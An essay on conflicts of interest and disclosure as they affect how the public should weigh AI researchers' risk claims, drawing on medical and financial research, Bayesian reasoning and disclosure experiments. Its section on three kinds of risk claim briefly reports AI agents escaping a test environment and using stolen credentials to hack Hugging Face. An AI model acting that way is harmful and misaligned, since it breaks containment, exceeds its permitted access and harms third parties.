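# Affiliation, disclosure and trust in AI researchers' public risk claims

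## Conflicts of interest, disclosure and public claims about AI risk

Much of what the public hears about the dangers of artificial intelligence comes from people with ties to the companies that build it. Some work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or used to. Others own shares in an AI company, take research money from it, or test its models at its invitation. Some of these people warn that AI could kill everyone, and others say the fear is overblown. Both groups are making risk claims, which are public statements about how dangerous AI is or will be. Listeners who can't check such a claim have to decide how much the speaker's ties should count.

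Conflicts of interest were a problem long before AI. Patients face them when doctors take money from drug firms, and investors face them when analysts rate companies that their banks want as clients. Most of the research on conflicts of interest comes from medicine and finance, as do the definitions.

### What a conflict of interest is

*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 National Academies chapter on dealings between physicians and industry, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's job, such as the patient's welfare or honest research. Secondary interests include income, promotion, recognition, and favours to friends and colleagues. For public claims about AI risk, the primary interest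 is telling the public the truth about the danger. The speaker has a conflict if they gain or lose by what the audience comes to believe, regardless of whether it is true.

Saying that a researcher has a conflict of interest describes their situation and doesn't accuse them of anything. The conflict exists whether or not money sways them. The National Academies look at circumstances because outsiders usually can't establish motives, and often can't judge the decision itself until the damage is done. Newspaper readers are in the same position with AI, because they can't see a researcher's motives or rerun the safety tests.

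Money gets most of the attention because it is easier to count, and so to regulate, than other interests. The National Academies give this reason and don't claim that money corrupts more. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, also include power and status, and *Conflict of interest*, a glossary entry for health journalists, adds ideology. But if a strong belief is enough to create a conflict, nearly everyone who speaks about AI risk has one, and the term no longer distinguishes between speakers. A narrower test is whether the speaker would lose something by changing their mind, such as a job, a following or a circle of friends. By that test, some people with no money at stake still have a serious conflict.

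Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. The National Academies judge the likelihood of undue influence by the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much latitude the person has in reaching a judgement. They judge the possible harm by what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone holds the professional to account. Shares in a small biotechnology company, whose value may depend on one clinical trial, are a more serious conflict than an occasional speaking fee. An AI researcher with a large shareholding who tells an interviewer how likely human extinction is would rate as severe on nearly all of these criteria.

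### Intended and unintended bias

A speaker's interests can bias their claims in two ways. Intended bias is knowingly misstating the truth for gain. Unintended bias occurs when an honest person's judgement shifts toward what benefits them, so they believe the biased claim they make.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe a physician who is sure that treatment B pays better than treatment A, is unsure which works better, and concludes in good faith that it could well be B. The less clear the evidence, the easier it is to reach that conclusion. They think most people picture only deliberate bias, where the physician knows that A is best for the patient and prescribes B for the money. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, attribute the unintended bias to self-interest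 working automatically and often unconsciously, while working out what one owes to others tends to take deliberate thought.

The best reason to take unintended bias seriously is a set of experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. In one of them, 112 people in groups of four played the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. All four read the same information. The agents first gave public advice on behalf of their side. Each agent then wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were told to be as impartial as possible, and earned a $3 bonus if their valuation was within $3 million of the estimate from a panel of accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million.

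The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. If they had merely been putting on a show for their clients, they would have dropped it in private. The agents had some idea that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors'.

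Some of these agents earned a flat $9 whatever price the two sides agreed on, and they also leaned toward their own side. In a further experiment every agent received flat pay, and the gap persisted, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million, so serving a side was apparently enough to produce it. Moore and colleagues also found no significant effect of the kind of pay, but that result deserves less weight because 56 agents spread over six conditions is about nine in each, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Professionals also leaned toward their clients. When 139 working auditors judged five sets of questionable accounts, those who imagined that the company had hired them approved 29 percent, and those who imagined working for an outside investor approved 21 percent. That gap is modest and the cases were hypothetical, but a line about who the client was sufficed to produce it.

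Professional pride may even lead people to accept conflicts of interest. *Policy solutions to conflicts of interest* describes advisers who accept a conflict because they feel entitled to the benefit or trust their professionalism to protect them, and who still firmly believe they are unbiased.

In September 2026, current and former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind recorded video testimonials for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They said their concerns about existential risk were sincere and not marketing, according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They may well be sincere, but sincerity rules out only intentional bias. The same limit applies to a colleague who sincerely believes that the company has the danger under control.

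### Why disclosure became the usual remedy

Disclosure means telling the audience about a conflict of interest, by choice or because a rule requires it. Loewenstein and colleagues observe that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy in business, government, the media or universities either includes disclosure or consists entirely of it.

Cain's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes how disclosure became a common response to conflicts of interest. By 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, sometimes from the same clients, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission responded with rules that made auditors reveal what each client paid them and for what. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its stock a "buy" or "strong buy", and Enron had paid investment banks $323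 million in underwriting fees over the years. Financial television channels then began to require analysts to state their conflicts on air. In medicine, societies that could not agree on what to do about gifts from drug companies could mostly agree on disclosure. However, one survey that Cain cites found that scientific authors disclosed less than one percent of their conflicts.

In theory, disclosure works because an audience that knows about an adviser's interest relies less on the advice or corrects for the bias. Advisers who want to be believed then have a reason to avoid conflicts. According to Cain, this requires that the audience can estimate how far the conflict has biased the advice and correct for it, and that the disclosure itself does no harm that the audience fails to correct. These conditions are demanding, and in some experiments disclosure left the audience worse off than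 no disclosure would have. Unintended bias makes the estimate even harder, since the adviser doesn't know the right correction either.

Cain's charitable explanation for why disclosure is so popular is that it looks sensible and few people know its pitfalls. The less charitable explanation is that it suits the people it regulates, because it asks little of them and lets them keep their ties. Drug firms often support disclosure laws because the alternative is that researchers cut their ties to the firms. Accounting firms fought a ban on selling audits and consulting to the same client by insisting that disclosure was enough. Disclosure also shifts responsibility to the audience. Tobacco companies were forced to carry warning labels, and later cited those labels in court as evidence that smokers knew the risks.

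Still, Cain concedes that removing a conflict altogether can do more harm than good. This matters for AI because allowing only people without ties to speak would silence most of those who have worked with the newest models.

### Three kinds of risk claim

A tie to an AI company affects some kinds of claims differently from others, so it helps to separate a speaker's reports of events inside a company, forecasts of harm, and judgements of an employer's behaviour.

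In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models (Kelvin Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Speakers can report events like this because their affiliation gives them access. A conflict of interest can still do harm, mostly through what the company leaves out, which outsiders rarely learn. But other people can examine the traces an event leaves. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

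Forecasts are much harder to check. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in one of the Palisade videos that he saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI could lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". Nothing that happens in the next few years is likely to show whether 10 percent was right, and a colleague who said 1 percent or 50 percent would be just as hard to refute. Inside knowledge helps somewhat, because staff see models before the public does. But predicting the fate of humanity from what a model can do today is still a matter of judgement, and unintended bias can affect a claim most when so much is left to judgement.

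When researchers criticise an employer's conduct, the employer usually disputes their account. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he believed the company had done so because the three put safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI said that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni has a reputation to protect and a reason to resent the company, while OpenAI has to keep the confidence of its staff and the public. Outsiders could in principle check some of the facts, but the company holds most of the records, and the main disagreement is about motive, which outsiders are least able to establish.

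In practice, people mix judgements about companies' conduct with forecasts. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI, said in his testimonial that the leading companies are racing each other "kind of blindfolded", and that it is anybody's guess whether the result is a cure for cancer, mass unemployment or everyone's death. He is well placed to judge how the companies are conducting the race, but his job gives him less authority on how it will turn out.

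### Who speaks, and what ties them

Employees of AI companies have the most obvious conflicts of interest, but people who say that warnings about AI risk are exaggerated also have interests, as do people who campaign on those warnings.

| Speaker | Possible financial ties | Possible other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Employees and executives | Salary, bonuses, shares | Career, loyalty to colleagues, belief in the company's mission |
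| Former employees | Shares they still hold, a job at a rival | Old friendships, a grievance, a reputation for having left on principle |
| Academics with company funding | Grants, consulting fees, free computing power | Access to models and data, co-authors inside the company |
| Evaluators who test models from outside | Fees, or funding from donors with a stake in AI | Access that the company can withdraw, hopes of a later job there |
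| Campaigners | Donations that depend on public concern | Ideology, standing within a movement |
| Critics of the warnings | Shares or jobs in AI, grants for competing research | Ideology, a long public record of scepticism |

The same person may appear in several rows. Geoffrey Irving, who took part in Palisade's project, has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and is now chief scientist of an AI nonprofit. Co-authorship is a tie that is easy to overlook. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Catherina Gioino (2026) quotes two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Both write papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. This gave them a reason to stay on good terms with company staff, and probably also more knowledge of the companies than most outsiders have.

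In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field behind today's chatbots. About 28 percent had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 the share was above a third. The field's main association, the ACL, did not require authors to state their conflicts. Bosten and Kleinberg use a broad definition that counts every company affiliation as a conflict. An affiliation printed under an author's name already partly discloses that conflict, but it would not tell readers about the author's grants or shares.

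Research on social media suggests that many ties to industry go undisclosed. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that one in five papers indicated a tie to industry, while public records showed ties for half of the papers. When reviewers and editors are counted as well as authors, only about one in five papers was likely to have been independent of industry at every stage. Ties may be even more common than this, because public records seldom reveal shareholdings, consulting work or unrestricted gifts.

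Ties to AI companies can also run through donors. Nafeez Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that a supposedly independent United Nations panel on AI had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, which the panel had assessed. A member of such a panel could still truthfully say that they owned no shares in these companies and drew no salary from them.

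It is also not always obvious whether an interest would lead someone to overstate a risk or understate it. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic planned to caution investors in its coming share sale that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning could deter investors, but it could also advertise how powerful the product is, or protect the company in court later, much as the labels protected the tobacco firms. Anyone weighing a risk claim therefore has to ask when a tie should lower their trust in the speaker and when it should raise it. A tie might raise trust because the speaker has seen what others haven't, or because the claim goes against the speaker's own interest. Another question is whether disclosing the tie helps an audience tell these cases apart.

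## How much a speaker's interests should change what we believe

A listener who can't check a risk claim can still ask how much more likely the speaker would be to make it if the danger were real than if it weren't. A warning is no evidence of danger if the researcher would have issued it either way, and it is conclusive if only a real danger could have led them to issue it. Most speakers fall between these extremes, and their position depends partly on their interests.

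Probability theory makes this precise. The likelihood ratio of a statement is the probability that the speaker would make it if the danger is real, divided by the probability that they would make it if the danger isn't real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express what the listener believed before hearing the statement, and the posterior odds what they should believe afterwards.

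### A worked example

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. A neutral speaker, well informed but fallible, warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a warning raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 percent. The table adds a speaker who gains from warnings, one who loses from them, and one who is equally likely to be either. All the figures are fictional.

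| Speaker | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Ratio of a warning | Belief after a warning | Ratio of silence | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| Gains from warnings | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| Loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% | 0.53 | 5.5% |
| Gains or loses, listener can't tell | 0.7 | 0.325 | 2.15 | 19% | 0.44 | 4.7% |

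The 19 percent in the last row is much closer to 14 than to 53 because, in this example, people who gain from warnings issue 87 percent of the warnings a listener hears. An unlabelled warning therefore probably came from one of them. Learning which kind of speaker it was would move the listener's belief to either 14 or 53 percent. That makes disclosure valuable, provided that it doesn't change how speakers behave.

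Silence here means a speaker had the chance to warn and didn't. Someone who gains from warnings would almost certainly have spoken up about a real danger, so their silence is as reassuring as a neutral speaker's. Someone who loses by warning would have kept quiet half the time even if the danger were real, so their silence is weak evidence of safety.

Listeners should discount a liar and an honest person with an unintended bias equally if the two would issue the same warnings in the same circumstances. Knowledge can offset bias. Suppose an insider gains from warnings but knows the technology so well that they warn with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it isn't. Their ratio is about 3.2, so their warning would raise the listener's belief to 26 percent, close to the 31 percent that the neutral speaker's warning would produce. Whether a tie should lower trust therefore depends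 on how much the speaker learned through it as well as on what they stand to gain.

In all these cases, the speaker's interest moves the likelihood ratio of a warning closer to 1 or further above it, but never below it. Discounting a warning means moving back toward the prior belief. A listener who concludes from a self-interested warning that the danger is less likely than they previously thought has overcorrected, unless they have another reason for suspicion.

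### Testimony against interest

The reluctant speaker's warning moved the listener most because people rarely raise false alarms when doing so harms them. For the same reason, we give weight to testimony against interest, meaning a statement that harms the speaker's interests if others believe it. A researcher who resigns to warn the public may be an example.

In a 1985 model of how rational decision makers use imperfect advice, the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that it can make sense to consult a biased source even when a neutral one is no harder to reach. Suppose the listener in the worked example will act only if they think the danger is more likely than not. A warning raises their estimate of its probability to 31 percent if it comes from the neutral speaker and to 53 percent if it comes from the biased, reluctant one, so only the reluctant speaker can change their decision.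 However, the reluctant speaker stays silent about half of the real dangers. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to the harm a proposal would do.

The principle only works if the listener knows whether the speaker stands to gain or lose from the claim, and people disagree about this for AI employees. A listener who mistakes someone who gains from warnings for someone who loses by them ends up 53 percent confident in the warning when the evidence supports only 14 percent. Ignoring the speaker's interests altogether would be a smaller mistake.

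Speakers also know that audiences find reluctant testimony persuasive. Chung and Harbaugh modeled, and tested in the laboratory, experts advising people who weren't sure whether the expert was biased. In the model, unbiased experts had a reason to recommend the opposite of what a biased expert would, because that made them more convincing. For the same reason, an AI researcher could overstate the danger to avoid looking like a company mouthpiece, or understate it to avoid looking like an alarmist.

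### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its source?

Logic textbooks warn against rejecting an argument because of who makes it. If a lobbyist for an AI company publishes a mathematical proof that a safety method works under stated assumptions, the lobbyist's salary does not affect whether the proof is valid. Readers can check each step, and once they have, they no longer rely on the lobbyist.

A speaker's interests matter when listeners have only the speaker's word to go on. If a researcher reports that an unreleased model frightened them, and gives no details, the only reason to believe it is that they probably wouldn't say so if it weren't true. Evidence about the researcher's interests bears directly on that reason. Almost everyone counts a speaker's expertise in favour of their claim, so it would be odd to call it a fallacy to count their shareholding against it.

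Most AI risk claims combine argument and testimony. A researcher may give an argument that experts can follow but most newspaper readers have to take as testimony. A speaker can also present sound arguments for one side and leave out equally sound ones for the other. Checking what they said won't reveal the omission, but knowing their interests might prompt a reader to look for it.

The objection has more force against people who dismiss research outright because of who paid for it. Roig-Loscertales (2026) uses a case study in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* to argue that nobody can assume industry-funded studies reach different results from others. He wants to abandon the notion of funding bias and stop treating private money as inherently corrupting. He is right that the size of the bias is an empirical question. But one case can't show that it is absent in general, and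 medicine has thousands of trials from which to measure it.

### How far funding shifts findings

The best-known measurement comes from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, pooled 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies funded in other ways. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

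Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. It had only four papers on harms, too few to support a useful finding.

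The sponsored studies' methods looked no worse than those of unsponsored studies on the standard checks, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A reader who checked only the methods section would have missed this bias, which is a reason to consider the source even when a study is open to inspection.

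Part of the gap between company-funded trials and others could be innocent, because companies pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals under different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

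Oostrom found that most of this effect came from publication bias. Sponsors were more likely to publish trials in which their drug did well, and the effect shrank when she included unpublished trials. She found no sign that sponsors had picked doses, patients or trial lengths to suit their drug, although she could only test the features that trials recorded. The effect was also smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. So the published record could mislead doctors even if every trial in it was honest. The AI equivalent would be a company that lets staff talk freely about reassuring test results but requires permission to discuss the others.

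Other estimates are lower, and they suggest that the funder's control matters more than the money. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (2023), Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues combined studies covering 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and the size of the reported benefit. But in trials with a high risk of funder influence, the benefit was exaggerated by 12 percent on average. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, a preliminary analysis from a larger project presented in 2022, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues did find an exaggeration of about 10 percent in commercially funded trials overall. For AI, these findings are some reason to worry less about a grant without conditions than about an employer that approves what its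 researchers publish.

The bias may be much greater where researchers have more freedom in designing a study. DeSmog (2026), a climate news site, reported on a study of research into eating meat, which found that the odds of a favourable result were sixteen times higher for studies with industry links. That would turn a 20 percent chance of a favourable result into an 80 percent chance. Navid Teimouri, the lead author, thought nutrition is complex enough for researchers to know in advance which design will produce which result. For instance, they can study undernourished people, whom meat often helps.

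In the worked example, the fictional speaker who gains from warnings issues 2.4 times as many as the neutral one, counting both true and false alarms. As a rough comparison, the average sponsored drug study in the Cochrane review is far less biased. But a drug trial has a protocol, a control group and a fixed outcome, while someone forecasting the effects of AI has none of these. If having more latitude increases bias, as the meat research suggests, a forecaster could well be closer to the fictional speaker than to the drug trial.

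Funding can also shift what researchers study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how tobacco firms promoted research into asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. The research was real and even important, but it drew attention away from cigarettes. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Papers with ties to social media companies were overrepresented in research on why users share false stories and scarce in research on how the platforms themselves work. The data can't show that company money caused this. If it did, discounting individual papers wouldn't help, because the missing research would never have been done.

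### When many speakers agree

If several speakers form their views independently, the listener can multiply their likelihood ratios. In the worked example, three independent warnings from neutral speakers have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises a 10 percent belief to 88 percent. If two of the speakers are only repeating the third, the combined ratio is still 4, and the belief should rise only to 31 percent.

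Real groups usually lie between these extremes. Suppose the three speakers are equally likely to have taken their view from one source or to have reached it independently. Their three warnings then have a ratio of about 6.3, which supports a belief of 41 percent. With ten such speakers the ratio falls to about 4.5, because unanimity among ten fallible people suggests that they share a source. More signatures on an open letter can therefore add very little evidence.

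Researchers at the same AI company see the same models and internal test results, so misleading results will mislead everyone who relies on them. Colleagues often share financial interests too, and asking more of them doesn't average out a bias they all share. People also adopt their friends' views and choose their jobs partly by what they already believe. If people who fear AI join safety teams, a survey of those teams will find a lot of fear, however large or small the danger is. A team of engineers who joined because they thought the fear was silly would be just as unrepresentative.

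Counting papers can make a group of researchers look more diverse than it is. In the social media research, such a count would include many of the same people several times. About half of the papers had ties to industry, but only 21 percent of the authors did. The most heavily supported tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of all company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Among authors with six or more papers in the leading journals, almost all had industry ties.

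Additional speakers can strengthen a claim even when they all rely on the same information. If nineteen of twenty people who look at the same test results find them alarming, the alarm isn't just one person's eccentric reading. Agreement counts for more when the speakers have different evidence and opposing interests, such as when an AI company's shareholder and a critic with no ties to the industry report the same failure.

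But adding an adviser isn't always an improvement. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal adviser whose information may be redundant, a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias, or both. In some cases the leader does best to drop the loyal adviser, because that keeps the better-informed one truthful. If the better-informed adviser's bias is large enough, the leader should drop that adviser instead.

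### When speakers anticipate the discount

So far the speakers have had fixed habits. In reality, a speaker who expects the audience to discount a claim can adjust the claim.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when a speaker can send any message without penalty and nobody can verify it. Suppose a danger could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The speaker knows the level and wants the listener to believe it is 10 points higher. If the listener took the speaker's figures at face value, the speaker would add 10. A listener who expects this subtracts 10, so the speaker adds 20, and so on, which means that no precise figure can be credible.

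A biased speaker can still be believed if the message is vague. In the model's equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the speaker reveals only which of a few ranges the danger falls into. Lecture notes from Columbia University derive the cut-off points for a simple version, in which neighbouring ranges differ in width by four times the bias. With a bias of 10 points, there are two ranges, 0 to 30 and 30 to 100, and the listener's best estimates are 15 and 65. A speaker who knows the level is exactly 30 would like the listener to believe 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so they gain nothing by naming the wrong range. Once the bias reaches 25 points, only one range is left, so the speaker's words carry no information.

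Crawford and Sobel show that communication can be more informative when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, while one whose interests are directly opposed can reveal nothing useful. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory experiments in which senders conveyed less as interests diverged, but still more than the theory predicts.

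A listener who suspects a speaker of leaning one way should pay little attention to exact numbers. When Neel Nanda puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more, such a listener can reasonably take him to be seriously worried, but shouldn't base any conclusions on the difference between 10 percent and 7 percent.

When a claim can be verified, listeners can learn more from a speaker's silence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, situations in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed these situations with the example of a salesman who knows the quality of his product and can prove it. If buyers assumed that a silent salesman's product was average, every salesman with a better one would show the proof, leaving only the worse ones silent.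 Buyers would then lower their estimate of the silent group, the best of those who remained would speak up, and so on until only those with the worst product stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers treat any withheld fact as bad news, so a salesman's best policy is to reveal everything.

When an AI company announces a safety test and never publishes the result, the public is entitled to suspect the worst. But silence justifies that suspicion only if outsiders can tell that the company is withholding something. If they don't know whether it ran the test, its silence may only mean that there is nothing to report. Likewise, an employee may be silent because they know nothing about the matter or because their contract forbids them to discuss it.

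Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman presents his most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of these. A message can therefore backfire even when the audience is rational. If a campaigner with every reason to frighten the audience can offer only a feeble example, the audience may conclude that no stronger one exists. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, study a similar reversal in politics, where negative information about a candidate strengthens a voter's support. They show that this can happen in a model of rational decision making, although observers often attribute it to motivated reasoning.

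Disclosing a speaker's interest changes how the audience interprets silence. In *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, Li and Liu (2022) model an expert who can withhold facts but not lie, and who may not know anything. If the audience has no idea which way the expert leans, silence leaves its estimate at 50, the middle of the scale. Suppose instead that there is an 80 percent chance the expert knows the truth, and the audience learns that the expert wants it to believe a figure 20 points too high. If the expert stays silent, the audience will suspect they are hiding a low figure, and by Li and Liu's equations its estimate falls to about 31. That suspicion is useful if the expert knew the truth, but misleading if they didn't. Li and Liu find that disclosure hurts the audience when the bias is small and the expert is unlikely to be informed, and helps otherwise.

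Li and Madarasz (2008) showed in *When mandatory disclosure hurts* that, with cheap talk, disclosure can do harm even when the expert certainly knows the truth. Suppose the listener in the earlier example knows that the speaker has a bias of 10 points but thinks it equally likely to point up or down. The two possible corrections cancel out, so the listener takes the speaker's figure more or less at face value. A speaker who leans upward and knows that the level is 40 says 50 and no higher, because 50 is what they want the listener to believe. The listener is never more than 10 points out. If a rule forces the speaker to disclose the direction of the bias, the listener starts to correct for it, and the speaker can no longer credibly give a figure, only one of the two broad ranges. The listener can then be as much as 35 points out.

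This result depends on the bias being small and its direction uncertain, which might be true of some AI researchers but not of a chief executive with a large shareholding. Chung and Harbaugh's work also suggests the opposite, since biased experts in their setting lied more when the audience was unsure of their bias. They conclude that transparency about incentives can improve communication but doesn't guarantee unbiased advice. All of these models assume that speakers know their own bias and can choose how far to act on it, whereas the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments barely noticed theirs.

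## What advisers do when their conflict of interest is disclosed

In the worked example, telling listeners which kind of speaker had issued a warning left them better informed, provided that disclosure didn't change how speakers behaved. Disclosure can change speakers' behavior in the cheap-talk models, but the speakers in those models calculate perfectly and feel no guilt. Psychologists and economists have tested how real people respond by rewarding advisers for misleading an audience, then comparing the advice they give when the audience knows about the reward with the advice they give when it doesn't.

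Disclosure made the advice worse in some of these experiments, but in others it made no difference or improved it. Much of the disagreement seems to result from details of design, such as what the advisers earned and what sort of job they thought they were doing.

### Advice about jars of coins

In 2005 Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University estimated the value of the coins in six jars. Sixty-seven of them were advisers, who could examine each jar up close and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The other 80 were estimators, who didn't know the range. For each jar, an estimator read a value suggested by an adviser, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and then wrote down their own estimate. The experimenters shuffled the advice each time so that an adviser couldn't build a reputation with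 any one estimator.

Estimators earned $5 for coming within 50 cents of the true value, less if they were further off, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, so they gained from accurate estimates. The other advisers earned more the further the estimate rose above the true value, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. For half of these conflicted advisers, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid. Estimators advised by the other half saw no such note. Only one round, drawn at random at the end, counted for payment.

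All the advisers also wrote down a private best guess, earning up to $2 for accuracy. This showed what they believed as well as what they told the estimators. The jars' true values averaged $18.16, and the table gives the average results per jar.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, no disclosure | Adviser gains from high estimates, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
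| Adviser's private guess | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest gave estimates $3.32 above their private guesses when the estimator didn't know about the conflict, and $7.10 above when the estimator did. Estimators seem to have trusted the advice a bit less after a disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Estimators who were told of the conflict made larger errors and earned about a fifth less than those who weren't, while their advisers earned about a quarter more. The increase in errors was statistically significant, but the differences in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold.

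With disclosure, the average estimate in the table was $18.14, almost exactly right, partly because nearly everyone underestimated the jars. Even the advisers who gained from accuracy guessed $18.39 on average for a jar that held $27.06. Exaggerated advice therefore happened to push estimates toward the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. Large overestimates and large underestimates also cancelled out in the average.

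Cain and his co-authors tried to correct for this by scoring the estimators against the unconflicted advisers' private guesses instead of the true values. On that measure, disclosure cut the estimators' earnings from $1.89 to $1.42 a round, a significant difference. The correction is reasonable, but a result that didn't need it would be stronger. They also excluded two suggestions from one adviser in the disclosure group, who had valued one jar at one cent and another at $4,000.

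### Advice about house prices

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, replaced the jars with houses, which people are better at valuing. Cain's dissertation describes an experiment of this design with 261 people, 126 of them advisers. The estimators had to estimate the sale prices of four houses near the university, which ranged from $175,000 to just over $200,000. They had a photograph, a map and basic facts such as the number of bedrooms. The advisers also had tax assessments and the sale prices of similar houses nearby.

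Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, and in the last two rounds both learned what the previous house had sold for. This gave estimators some chance to catch an adviser who was misleading them. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict copied out by hand a sentence saying that they were required to inform the estimator that they gained from a high estimate. Another group wrote a similar sentence saying that they gained from an accurate estimate. This second group's advice was no different from that of advisers who also gained from accuracy but disclosed nothing, so writing a disclosure didn't by itself distort advice.

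The conflicted advisers privately valued the houses at about $203,000 on average, whether or not they had to disclose their conflict. But they suggested $236,138 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Disclosure raised their exaggeration, measured against their private guesses, from $31,351 to $51,562.

This time the estimators clearly discounted more after a disclosure, going $25,609 below the advice on average, compared with $11,216 when they didn't know about the conflict. That still wasn't enough to lower their estimates, which averaged $229,605 with disclosure and $221,209 without, although a gap of that size could be chance. Their earnings fell significantly with disclosure, from $1.37 to $0.87 a round. Estimators whose advisers gained from accuracy earned $1.86. The conflicted advisers earned slightly more with disclosure, but that could also be chance.

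The result for advisers is stronger than the result for audiences. Estimators lost money because their estimates were slightly higher and slightly more scattered, and neither change was significant on its own. The pay scale probably magnified the loss, since anyone whose estimate was off by more than $25,000 earned nothing. Hearing the real prices didn't noticeably help them, but they got only two rounds of feedback. Cain says it would be a mistake to conclude from these studies that disclosure is generally counterproductive.

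The private guesses also show that Cain's advisers knew they were exaggerating, because they valued the houses about the same whatever their incentives were. In contrast, Moore and colleagues' agents, who valued a company for the buyer or the seller, still favored their own side in private, even when they were paid for accuracy. Both of Cain's experiments therefore measure how disclosure affects intentional bias, and they are much weaker evidence about a researcher who sincerely believes a biased forecast.

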